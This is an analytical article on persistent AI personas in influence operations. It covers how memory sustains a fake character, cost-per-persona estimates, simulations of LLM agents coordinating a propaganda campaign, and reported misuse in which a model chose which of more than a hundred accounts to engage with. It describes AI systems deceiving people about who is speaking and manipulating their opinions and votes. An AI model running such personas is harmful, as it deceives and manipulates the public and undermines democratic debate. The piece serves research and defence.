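# Persistent AI personas in coordinated influence operations

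## Influence operations, sockpuppets and AI personas

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it. The people who run such operations have long used invented characters, such as a worried mother, a veteran or a local reporter, each with a name, a photograph and opinions that suit the sponsor. Until recently, either a human wrote the character's words or a simple program repeated a few fixed lines. With large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, software can now write in the character's voice, keep notes on the people the character has talked to, and carry on for weeks or months. A character run this way is a persistent AI persona, and it is an open question how much difference it makes compared with an ordinary fake account.

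### Deception about who is speaking

Definitions of an influence operation differ in detail but agree that it involves concealment. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) defines influence operations as efforts to influence public debate or decision-making that rely "in part or in whole on covert activity". OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) similarly defines them as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes by actors who hide their identity or intentions. Both definitions exclude openly sponsored advertisements, however slanted, but neither requires the content to be false. Nimmo reserves the word "disinformation" for the deliberate spreading of false information, and some of the most consequential operations used genuine documents stolen by hackers.

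Social media companies police something narrower, which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, applies the term to networks under common control in which false identities are central and the operators "use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". The rule applies regardless of what a network posts, even if it is all true. An earlier version also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has since dropped that condition, so its counts of networks from different years may not be comparable. In looser use, the term covers any group of accounts that work together and mislead others about who they are.

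### One fake nurse in three forms

A persona is an identity with a name, a history and a voice. An operator can invent a persona or steal one from a real person, and a single persona may span several accounts. For example, an operator who wants Ohio voters to reject a hospital levy might invent Beth Kowalski, a 43-year-old nurse from Dayton who works nights and is fed up with administrators, and give her a Facebook profile, an X account and an email address.

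In the cheapest version, Beth is a bot. A program watches for the words "hospital levy" and posts one of forty prewritten sentences. When a reader asks which hospital she works at, the program either doesn't reply or posts another of the forty. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) described the typical political bot of the time as a hard-coded script that couldn't take part in a conversation.

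In the second version, an employee writes Beth's posts by hand, which makes the account a sockpuppet. He can name a hospital, complain about the parking and, if he keeps notes, remember that another user's mother is ill. Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017), in *An Army of Me*, used "sockpuppet" more broadly for any account whose owner has at least one other. Gorwa and Guilbeault would reserve the word for fake accounts under manual control, a definition that fits influence operations better.

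An employee who runs personas by hand works limited hours and probably runs several at once. Kumar and colleagues identified 3,656 sockpuppets in the comment sections of nine websites and found that two accounts with the same owner wrote more like each other than like ordinary users. This suggests that keeping voices distinct takes effort, though most of those owners had just two accounts, on news, music, games and sports sites, so the finding may not apply to trained staff.

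In the third version, a language model writes Beth. In March, a woman named Maria mentions in a nurses' group that her mother is having a hip replaced. In May, Beth asks how the hip is doing, and a week later, when Maria brings up the levy, Beth gives her opinion on it. The operator may not have been involved in any of these exchanges. This Beth is a persistent AI persona because a model supplies the words and makes at least some of the choices, and because stored memory keeps the character consistent over the two months.

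Real accounts often mix these forms. Gorwa and Guilbeault use the established term "cyborg" for an account that combines software with human work, and they note that nobody has settled how much automation an account needs to count as one. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) advises researchers to ask how people and software divide the labour and decisions, which is usually more informative than asking whether an account is automated.

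### How a model keeps up a character

A language model on its own retains nothing from one exchange to the next. It continues whatever text the surrounding software gives it, so any persistence has to come from that software.

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the persistent AI persona, built for a harmless purpose, a simulated town of 25 characters. Each character had a one-paragraph description and a running log, in plain English, of what it had seen, done and thought. Before each action, the software ranked the log entries by how recent, important and relevant they were, and gave the highest-ranked ones to the model. The model also periodically condensed the log into general conclusions, which were added to the log. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the software includes the description in every request, which keeps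 the character consistent.

When Maria writes in May, the software finds the March entry about the hip and adds it to the prompt beside the description of a tired night nurse. The model only has to write the next message. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes such systems as a loop in which each reply depends on the incoming message, the records retrieved from memory and the current goal, and the software updates the records after each reply. In an influence operation, the political purpose is part of the goal, which can stay the same while the conversation changes subject.

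*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, found that operations increasingly rely on persistent memory files. Its examples are files of doctrine, banned words and approved sources, which keep a campaign's message consistent but don't store personal details about the people its personas talk to.

With this kind of memory, characters in Park and colleagues' town sometimes missed the relevant entry, embellished a real one or spoke too formally. The trial covered only two days of game time. Du adds that repeated summarising removes rare details and that one false entry can mislead many later replies. Beth might therefore forget the hip, or mention a nonexistent second son for weeks.

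Characters also fade within a single long conversation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, in which four recent models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The same models, acting as judges, scored how strongly the symptoms showed on a scale from 0 to 54. Without correction, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Repeating the full description during the conversation slowed the later decline by 35 to 38 per cent. Tailored corrections from a separate monitoring model slowed it by 87 per cent but did not stop it.

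That result probably overstates how much a character like Beth would drift. Leins and colleagues chose characters with strong personalities because mild ones hardly drift, and a comment thread seldom runs to 28 turns. It would be harder to keep the character consistent in a long private correspondence.

### Four levels of AI use

"AI-powered" can describe anything from a slogan translated by a model to a model that corresponds with voters. The jobs an operator may give a model fall into four levels.

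| Level | What the model does | In the case of the Ohio nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | Writes or translates on request, while a person chooses, edits and posts | An employee asks for ten complaints about hospital managers and posts the best two |
| Running a content pipeline | Produces material in bulk to a standing recipe, inside software that feeds it sources and formats the results | Every morning a program turns the local news into posts in Beth's voice |
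| Orchestrating accounts | Selects which account acts, when and how, as well as writing text | Beth's account comments on a councillor's post, two others like the comment, and a fourth does nothing |
| Conducting live conversations | Answers real people turn by turn | The model writes the replies to Maria's private messages |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) already documents a case of the third level, a commercial operation in which Claude determined whether more than a hundred accounts would like, share, comment on or ignore particular posts.

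An operation need not move through the levels in order. It can hold live conversations from one account, with no other accounts to orchestrate. The levels also don't specify how closely people supervise the system. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) uses supervision as the basis of a separate scheme. In manual use, people direct all the writing. In semi-automated use, they set the strategy and review the output, and in fully automated use, the system writes, responds and adapts in a continuous loop. Both schemes can describe the same operation. For example, a worker who pastes Maria's messages into a chatbot and copies out the answers is conducting a live conversation in manual mode. Using AI only for drafting never amounts to a persistent AI persona, because the employee still does the remembering and choosing.

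### Persistence, automation and relationship-building

Persistence, automation and relationship-building are separate properties of an online persona. A scripted bot may post under the same name for six years without exchanging messages with anyone. An employee who writes a persona's messages by hand can win someone's trust without any automation, while a model that answers thousands of strangers from throwaway accounts is automated but not persistent. The only dependence among the three is that relationship-building, meaning repeated two-way contact intended to earn trust, needs an identity that lasts as long as the relationship.

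*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* recommends measuring such properties by degree instead of marking each as present or absent. This matters when interpreting evidence, because ten thousand AI-written posts are evidence of automation but not of anyone coming to trust the poster. The "AI swarm" described in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) combines persistence with coordination, adaptation and other properties, so a campaign can fall well short of a swarm and still include a persona like Beth.

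### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo designed the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published in September 2020, so that investigators could compare operations while they were still running. It starts from the place where an operator plants a message, the insertion point, and looks for breakout moments, when real people carry the message into a new community. There are six categories:

1. The message stays in one community on one platform. Beth's posts circulate among people who already oppose the levy.
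2. Either the message reaches several communities on one platform, or the operator plants it on several platforms and it breaks out on none. Nimmo's example of the latter is Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network whose accounts drew reactions only from one another.
3. The message breaks out on several platforms but has not reached the mainstream media. Few operations stay here long, in Nimmo's view, because reporters notice them.
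4. Mainstream media carry it, as when a newspaper prints Beth's post as the voice of an angry nurse.
5. A celebrity, a politician or another prominent figure repeats it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

A category describes an operation at one moment, and operations move down as well as up.

The scale measures how far a message spreads, not whether it changes opinions. Nimmo reasons that outsiders cannot practically measure a shift in sentiment during a live operation but can track a message from one community to the next, and that a message has to reach people before it can change their minds. Reaching people does not guarantee that their minds will change. Russian operators organised two opposing rallies in Houston in 2016, which Nimmo places in Category Six because the operators urged people to bring guns. Fewer than a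 dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt.

The scale is poor at measuring operations that work by building relationships. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits operations that seek virality and misses those that don't need wide exposure. Beth's two months with Maria would rate as Category One no matter what Maria came to believe. If Maria worked for a state senator and changed the senator's vote, the operation would rate as Category Six, but an investigator could only assign that rating by tracing the vote back to the conversation.

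### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can use theory and simulation to study operations that nobody has yet caught. *IO Factory* (2026), for example, represents an AI-enabled campaign as a traceable sequence inside a simulated platform. Such work shows what could happen if its designers' assumptions about audience behavior hold. Campaigns that people ran by hand provide the baseline, since patient operators built trust through fake identities long before language models existed.

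Platforms hold login records, IP addresses and the links between accounts. Wanless (2020) observed in *On Disinformation* that understanding of influence operations had come largely from platform data. Even with this data, a platform may be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote a given message. AI developers see a different part of an operation. Anthropic can often see an operator plan a campaign and write its material, but cannot see what happens once the operation goes live. Operators also divide their work between companies. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes groups that planned with ChatGPT and carried out the work with other models. If operators use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, no developer can see what they do with it.

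Court records, leaked files and journalists' investigations can reveal budgets, instructions and clients, though a contractor's sales documents may exaggerate what its product does. Only persuasion experiments directly measure whether a conversation changes minds, but they do so under controlled conditions and usually without the months of acquaintance that set Beth apart.

Detection studies, which test whether people or software can recognise fake accounts, need a set of accounts known to be real or fake. Gorwa and Guilbeault pointed out that researchers can rarely be certain which are which, because the labels come from people, who are not very good at spotting bots. Attribution, the judgement of who ran or paid for an operation, is even harder because a careful operator can fake an IP address and many other technical traces.

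## What theory and simulation predict

The case that persistent AI personas differ in kind from sockpuppets still rests mostly on argument. Schroeder and colleagues made it in a policy article in *Science* in January 2026. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

1. keep lasting identities and memories,
2. pursue shared objectives together while varying their tone and content,
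3. adjust in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and human replies,
4. need very little human oversight, and
5. can work on several platforms.

A persona like Beth needs memory and the ability to adjust to replies. The other properties mainly let one operator run many such personas at once.

Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they foresee "conditional claims that may materialize". They expect these harms mainly on platforms where recommendation systems, advertising and moderation reward coordinated posting, and where engagement earns more than authenticity. They also name trends that could reduce the harms, such as people moving to smaller communities and relying more on verified news outlets. A swarm could cause some of the harms without befriending anyone, for example by harassing a journalist or filling the web with propaganda for future models to learn from.

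### What a model would add to a sockpuppet

**Memory and trust.** An employee running a sockpuppet can befriend a target like Maria and keep notes on her family, but working hours limit how many such friendships one employee can maintain. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) cites a Russian news report that Cyber Front Z, a pro-Kremlin operation, expected its staff to write 200 comments a shift. At five messages a day per friend, an employee could keep up 40 friendships and do nothing else. With a model, the number of friendships no longer depends on the number of staff, and a persona like Beth can reply at any hour. Schroeder and colleagues think this constant presence would let agents settle into a community and gradually shift its conversation. The prediction assumes that the stored memory stays accurate for months. It also assumes that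 people who trust Beth because she asked about a hip will trust her opinion of a hospital levy, which is far from obvious.

**Personalized replies.** The more time employees spend tailoring each message, the fewer they can write. Musser notes that human propagandists often resort to pasting the same text repeatedly. A model with a person's history in its prompt can write them a personal reply about as quickly as a generic one, so the operator no longer has to choose between tailoring and volume. It is less clear how much tailoring adds to persuasion. Language models have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory conversations, but that doesn't mean the personal details caused the change.

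**Small communities.** An employee needs about as long to become a regular in a nurses' group with 300 members as in a group of 300,000, so a manager who pays by the hour will usually prefer the larger group. Cheaper labour makes smaller groups worth targeting. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that agents could map a social network, pick out receptive communities and work at the network's edges, where political mobilisation often starts.

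This casts some doubt on their hope that a move to smaller communities would reduce the harm. In a small group, Beth has fewer competing voices and more repeated contact with the same people. But members may also know each other offline, and a persona posing as a nurse from Dayton will eventually meet a real one, who may notice that its story is false.

**Synthetic consensus.** Making five accounts agree is probably the oldest use of sockpuppets. It works less well when one person writes all five, because they sound alike. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI models to remove that weakness. This worries them because people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think more than to evidence, and because a crowd's combined judgement is better than an expert's only if its members judge independently, which accounts under common control do not.

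Accounts can create a false consensus without befriending anyone, but five regulars whom a user has known for months would presumably sway her more than five strangers. However, accounts that work together leave patterns that detectors can look for.

**Learning from feedback.** The manager of a troll farm (an office of people paid to run fake accounts) can see which posts did well and change next week's instructions. Schroeder and colleagues imagine swarms running millions of small A/B tests, in which the operator shows people different versions of a message and keeps the one that does better.

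The number looks too high. By the standard formula, telling a 6 per cent reply rate from a 5 per cent one takes about 8,000 recipients per version, so a million tests of that kind would need 16 billion exposures. Smaller samples can reveal bigger differences, but an operator with few readers still can't learn much, however fast the software is. The operator also sees likes and replies within hours but can't see how Maria votes, because her ballot is secret. A system that learns from likes and replies will get better at keeping her talking, which may or may not influence her vote on the levy.

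### What a persona costs

The remaining mechanism, cheaper labour, is the easiest to put into numbers. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word long, and charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). A persona's monthly cost is then

days × messages per day × (context tokens × input price + reply tokens × output price) + accounts + supervision

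Suppose Beth sends 20 messages a day for 30 days. For each message, the software gives the model 8,000 tokens containing Beth's description, the relevant memories and the recent conversation. The model writes 300 tokens, including some reasoning that Maria never sees. These figures are assumptions, and a longer correspondence would need more context.

OpenAI's budget model, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). The price tracker ModelIndex lists the mid-priced model, GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 and $10 (*GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed*, 2026) and the top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 and $40 (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026).

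The human comparison uses wages that Musser gathered from reports on Russian operations, $1.41 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. Under his assumptions about hours, that is roughly $340 to $1,525 a month. An employee who runs ten accounts at Cyber Front Z's pace writes 20 messages a day for each, the same number as Beth. Musser assumed that people can review a model's drafts two to ten times faster than they can write posts, so the same employee could check the output of 20 to 100 personas.

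| Item | Cost per persona per month |
|---|---|
| Text from GPT-6 Luna | $0.57 |
| Text from GPT-6.2 Sol | $11.40 |
| Text from GPT-6.2 Astra | $45.60 |
| An employee who writes everything for ten personas | $34 to $152 |
| An employee who reviews every message a model drafts | $3 to $76 |

The budget model's text costs almost nothing, and supervision costs at least five times as much. Text from the top model can alone cost more than the cheapest Russian employee. OpenAI charges less for input that a model has recently processed, so Sol's bill would drop from $11.40 to $6.84 if half of Beth's context qualified. The supervision estimate is probably low for this kind of work, because a reviewer can't judge a reply to Maria without knowing what Beth told her in March.

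The table leaves out accounts because they cost the same whoever does the writing. Somebody has to set them up, keep them in good standing and replace the ones that platforms remove. Musser notes that maintaining a large stock of accounts often costs more than producing the content. If Beth's accounts cost $50 a month (a made-up figure), the total cost of the handwritten version is between $84 and $202. Switching to Luna without supervision cuts that by between 40 and 75 per cent. The main remaining costs are the accounts and any supervision.

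### How the price has changed since 2023

Musser's own model dealt with short standalone posts of about 40 tokens. He compared the cost of writing a post by hand with the cost of having a model draft it and a person check it. Drafting with a model is cheaper when

(w / αL + IC) / p < w / L

Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α is how many times faster reviewing is than writing, IC is the cost of running the model for one draft, and p is the share of drafts good enough to use. The cost of running the model was already small next to wages, so the condition is roughly α > 1/p. If reviewing is five times faster than writing, the model saves money when more than one draft in five is usable.

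Reliable figures were scarce, so Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. On average, a post written by hand cost 44 cents, and a model became worthwhile when about 25 per cent of its drafts were usable. A very reliable model cut the cost of content by up to 70 per cent.

A persona with a memory would have been much less economical in 2023. Musser gives GPT-4's price as $0.00006 a token. If that rate applied to all 8,300 tokens in one of Beth's replies, the reply would have cost about 50 cents, slightly more than paying a person to write a post. With GPT-6 Luna, it costs about a tenth of a cent. The fall in price since 2023 hardly matters for standalone posts, which were already cheap to generate, but it matters much more for personas that reread their notes before every message.

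Prices will probably keep falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped 13-fold a year. At that rate, Sol's $11.40 would be under a dollar next year. The decline slows after a level of performance is first reached, from 75-fold a year initially to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, but not whether a model can stay in character for three months. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

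Developers can raise an operator's costs by catching and banning accounts, but Musser found that this works poorly once open-weight models are good enough. In one of his scenarios, the best open model does 90 per cent as well as the private one. Even ideal monitoring then adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts, because the operator switches to the open model.

### Simulated campaigns

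Simulations can test whether models coordinate without a person directing them, which an analysis of costs can't. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) simulated a small version of X with 50 agents, all running on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. Each agent had a persona and a memory of its past interactions.

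The researchers tested three arrangements. In the first, the operators knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also met every five rounds to review results and propose tactics, and a separate agent ranked the proposals and returned the top five to the group. The researchers ran each arrangement three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Strategy meetings |
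|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of operators' posts (ordinary users: 0.61 to 0.63) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Orlando and colleagues stress that knowing one's teammates worked almost as well as holding meetings, and conclude that an operation may not need a command structure. But they state in the main text that no arrangement included guidelines on how to coordinate, while in the appendix they describe the teammate prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the result is less surprising, because the operators had been told to coordinate.

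The simulation also supports the idea of amplification more than that of relationship-building. Ordinary users re-shared operators' posts more often as coordination increased, but they didn't comment more, and commenting is the closest thing in the simulation to a conversation. The operators' audience didn't become more diverse either. Over 80 per cent of sympathetic users took up the hashtag after seeing ten posts or fewer, while opponents needed to see many more. The rise in hashtag use may partly be noise, because the 42 per cent figure varied widely across its three runs.

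Under Schroeder and colleagues' definition, a swarm varies its tone and content. In this simulation, the operators' posts were far more alike than ordinary users' posts, and the similarity increased slightly as coordination improved. A more capable model with better instructions might produce more varied posts, but this variation doesn't seem to happen by default.

In *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, Ballon (2026) reports that the team later repeated the study with 500 agents and got consistent results. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that such automated coordination is "already technically possible". That seems right, because actual language models played the operators, and newer models are presumably at least as capable.

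A second line of work examines how many committed agents it takes to change a group's habits. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly drawn agents each chose a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its last few rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group. Groups of 24 still settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds.

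The researchers then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always played a different one. Once there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched. In comparable experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25 per cent of the group. In the AI groups, it ranged from 2 per cent (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent (a majority), depending on the model and the letter the group had started with. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned one of the letters without any added agents.

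There isn't much reason to think the human figure applies to a nurses' group of 40, where the operator would need ten personas like Beth. The players' only goal in the game is to match, and no letter is better than another. Maria gains nothing by agreeing with Beth about hospital funding, and she may have her own reasons to disagree.

### Why models persuading models says little about people

The models playing operators in these studies are examples of the thing under study, but the models playing the public are stand-ins for people, and nobody has shown that they respond to a campaign as people would. Ashery and colleagues say they don't treat their agents as proxies for human participants. The tipping point in their results ranged from 2 to 67 per cent depending on the model and letter, so a simulation of public opinion built on any one of those models would reflect the peculiarities of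 that model.

In Orlando and colleagues' study, the same model, Llama, wrote both the propaganda and the responses to it, and it may tend to re-share the kind of text it produces. The software also showed the simulated users up to 100 posts in every round, and a fifth of all accounts belonged to the campaign. Unlike these simulated users, real voters have other things to do, see an operation's posts among thousands of others, and mostly scroll past them.

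*IO Factory* simulates campaigns with up to 100,000 agents, but the agents' beliefs are variables its designers configured. Even at that scale, a shift in those variables doesn't show that voters' beliefs would shift too.

The simulations also don't capture how a relationship develops over time. Fifty rounds in which agents mostly re-share posts bear little resemblance to two months of messages about a sick mother. None of these simulations tests whether political advice is more persuasive when it comes from an acquaintance, which is the claimed difference between Beth and a bot.

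Schroeder and colleagues propose using simulation more modestly, to generate realistic traces of coordinated activity and test detectors on them. That mainly requires the simulated operators to behave realistically, though the audience's reactions still shape what the operators do next.

### The bottleneck objection

Sceptics think the discussion focuses on the wrong problem. They argue that propaganda lacks readers, especially readers who don't already agree with it, and has never lacked text. The misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier are well-known proponents of this view. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

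The objection has considerable support. At Musser's figure of 44 cents a post, 100,000 handwritten posts cost $44,000, a trivial sum for a government. Musser estimated from data released by Twitter that operators linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets by the end of 2021. If volume were enough to move opinion, these governments could already afford as much as they wanted, so cutting the cost to a tenth of a cent a post would not remove a real constraint.

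Posting more does not guarantee more readers. Schroeder and colleagues cite the 2016 Twitter campaign of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as evidence of the limits of human labour, which AI could lift. But the figures fit at least as well with the view that propaganda reaches the people who look for it, in which case more labour, human or artificial, would mostly add posts for the same one per cent. That view also fits the simulation, where better coordination brought more re-shares from an audience that was no more diverse.

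Operators also may not be trying to persuade anyone. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, who study influence operations at Clemson University. According to its introduction, Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. Warren, Linvill and their colleagues tracked invented stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. This weakens the objection in one respect, since a campaign can succeed without changing anyone's mind. But it also makes persistent personas look less useful, because an operator who wants a rumour to spread needs reach, and spending two months befriending Maria is a slow way to get it.

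### Do relationships escape it?

The point about distribution loses some force once Maria and Beth are friends. Beth doesn't need an algorithm to deliver her message or strangers to pass it on, because Maria will read it knowing it comes from Beth. The point about demand also loses some force. Few people go looking for propaganda about a hospital levy, but many would welcome someone who remembers to ask about their mother. Personal messages used to take more work than slogans because somebody had to remember each person, and AI has greatly reduced that work.

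The hard part becomes starting the relationship, because Beth has to find Maria and get her to reply. Suppose that one in ten strangers replies to Beth, one in five of those is still talking to her after two months, and one in twenty of those changes a vote. These rates are invented, and the last may be too high. At these rates, Beth changes one vote for every thousand people she contacts. Changing 300 votes on the levy would take 300,000 first messages, more than the population of many counties.

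Text would cost the operator far less than accounts. At two messages a day to each of the 6,000 people who stay in touch, the campaign would send about a million messages, which would cost around $1,000 to generate with GPT-6 Luna. Sending them at Beth's pace would take about 850 personas. At the assumed $50 a month per persona, their accounts would cost $85,000 over the two months, and each persona would have to approach some 350 strangers without anyone reporting it. The sceptics therefore seem to be right about winning votes one at a time, although the scarce resource is now accounts that avoid being shut down.

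The costs and benefits are different when the target has influence over others. If Maria advises a state senator, befriending her might be enough, and the operator doesn't need to contact 300,000 people. But a target that valuable already justifies hiring a person, who will probably be better at the job, so using an AI persona adds little beyond a small saving.

That leaves a middle group of people who have some influence, but not enough to justify an employee's salary: moderators of local groups, reporters on small newspapers, town councillors and branch secretaries of unions. Sending 5,000 of them two messages a day each for six months would take 1.8 million messages. At Cyber Front Z's pace, this would require about 70 employees, or several times as many if they had to look up each correspondent's history before writing. The Internet Research Agency had about 600 employees in 2014, according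 to reporting that Musser cites, so a state could have done this long ago if it had thought the results were worth the wages. A political consultancy with five staff could not have done so, but with a budget model it could generate the text for about $1,700. It would still have to pay for the accounts and find a way to check the personas' messages.

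## Persona campaigns run by people

Campaigns that people ran by hand show what a character like Beth can achieve without AI.

| Persona or network | Who ran it | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenna Abrams | Internet Research Agency, Russia | About three years, to 2017 | House Democrats released a list of the Agency's Twitter accounts |
| "Matt Skiber", rally organiser | Internet Research Agency | At least two months in 2016 | Facebook disclosed Russian advertising, and US prosecutors brought charges |
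| Alice Donovan | GRU, Russian military intelligence | February 2016 to late 2017 | A reporter obtained an FBI document |
| PeaceData's editors | People linked to the Internet Research Agency | Less than a year, to 2020 | The FBI tipped off Facebook |
| Endless Mayfly | Iran-aligned operators | April 2016 to at least November 2018 | Reddit users questioned a fake article |
| A pro-Western network | People associated with the US military | Nearly five years, to 2022 | Twitter and Meta removed the accounts |
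| Marcella Flores | Iran-aligned hackers | At least two years, to 2021 | A security company traced an attack |
| Team Jorge's avatars | Israeli contractors | Unknown | Reporters posed as clients |

Some of these personas posted publicly, and others sent private messages to one person at a time. Researchers know much more about the effects of the public posts than about the effects of the private messages.

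### Characters with an audience

Employees of the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg wrote the posts of Jenna Abrams, a persona presented as an outspoken American blogger, who had nearly 70,000 Twitter followers. According to a 2017 Daily Beast investigation, the account built a following with jokes and pop culture before turning to immigration, segregation and Donald Trump. The persona also had pages on WordPress, Medium, Telegram and Gab. *The Microcelebrity Performance Strategies of a Russian Troll Account* (Bruns, 2018) summarises a talk by the researcher Yiping Xia, who thought the account was interesting because of its distinct character.

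Abrams had plenty of contact with real people, much of it in public quarrels. The Independent's *Jenna Abrams* describes several with Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, between February 2015 and August 2016. The Agency gained free publicity when USA Today, the Washington Post and the BBC featured Abrams. Numerous outlets also reported her false claim that CNN had broadcast pornography in place of a food programme, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) recalled. The Society Pages attributes some of this success to overworked writers who needed viral tweets to fill their articles. This coverage would put Abrams in Category Four of the Breakout Scale.

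*United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, a US Department of Justice indictment from February 2018, gives the fullest account of the work behind such personas. By July 2016, the Agency had more than 80 employees on its American project. They worked day and night shifts to match US time zones and had lists of American holidays. Reviewers checked whether their posts looked authentic and told them how to improve. One employee later boasted to a relative that "the Americans believed that it was written by their people".

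These allegations have never gone to trial. The individual defendants never came to court, and in 2020 prosecutors dropped the charges against the two companies accused of funding the Agency. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who controlled both companies, said in 2023 that he had founded the Agency.

Few invented personas attract as large an audience as Abrams did. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) covers a set of campaigns that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. The operators used computer-generated faces, posed as independent news outlets and tweeted repeatedly at real users. Only 19 per cent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers, and the average tweet received 0.49 likes. Two videos reached hundreds of thousands of viewers, but one of them showed an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert and had no political content.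 The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a connection to the US military, so hiding that connection doesn't seem to have attracted readers.

Software was already doing part of the work before chatbots became capable. In February 2023, the journalism consortium Forbidden Stories published an investigation of Team Jorge, an Israeli group led by Tal Hanan that sold covert election work. Reporters posing as clients watched Hanan demonstrate a program that controlled more than 30,000 fake profiles. Many had accounts on several platforms, and some had Amazon accounts and bitcoin wallets to make them look real. As a test, the reporters had the group use the accounts to spread a rumour that an emu called Emmanuel had died.

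Hanan was trying to make a sale when he claimed to have worked on 33 presidential-level elections, 27 of them successfully, and he later denied wrongdoing. The test confirmed that one program could make many accounts post on command, but it didn't require any of the accounts to befriend anyone.

### What the Agency's tweets did to opinions

The best test of whether the Agency's public posts changed anyone's mind is a study by Gregory Eady, Tom Paskhalis and colleagues, published in *Nature Communications* in January 2023. They surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during 2016 and collected posts from the accounts each person followed. They then estimated how many posts from Russian influence accounts had appeared in each person's feed and compared that number with changes in the person's views.

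Eady and colleagues found that one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the Agency's content, the figure that Schroeder and colleagues cite. People who strongly identified as Republicans saw far more of the posts than others did. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting behaviour.

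This is good evidence that the tweets didn't move the average user. It is weaker evidence about the most exposed users, because one per cent of the sample is about 15 people. The researchers also couldn't tell which posts people had read, and they studied only Twitter, although by 2016 many of the Agency's groups on other platforms had hundreds of thousands of followers.

The study provides almost no evidence about private relationships, because Eady and colleagues counted posts in feeds and would have missed an email, a direct message or a phone call from a persona. They were also unlikely to have surveyed anyone who received one. The Agency kept a list of just over 100 Americans whom it had contacted through fake accounts. About 137 million people voted in 2016, so a random sample of 1,500 voters would have had roughly a one in 900 chance of including anyone on a list of 100.

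A survey of attitudes would also have measured the wrong outcome. The Agency approached many of these people because they already agreed with its personas, and it wanted them to act on those views.

### Recruits for real rallies

In June 2016, a member of a Texas grassroots group advised Matt Skiber, an online persona run by the Agency, to concentrate on "purple states like Colorado, Virginia & Florida". On 19 August, Skiber wrote back, recalled the advice, described rallies planned for Florida and asked for help publicizing them. The Texan agreed to share the event. Beth similarly asks Maria about the hip and later brings up the levy, but in Skiber's case an employee had to remember the earlier conversation or look it up.

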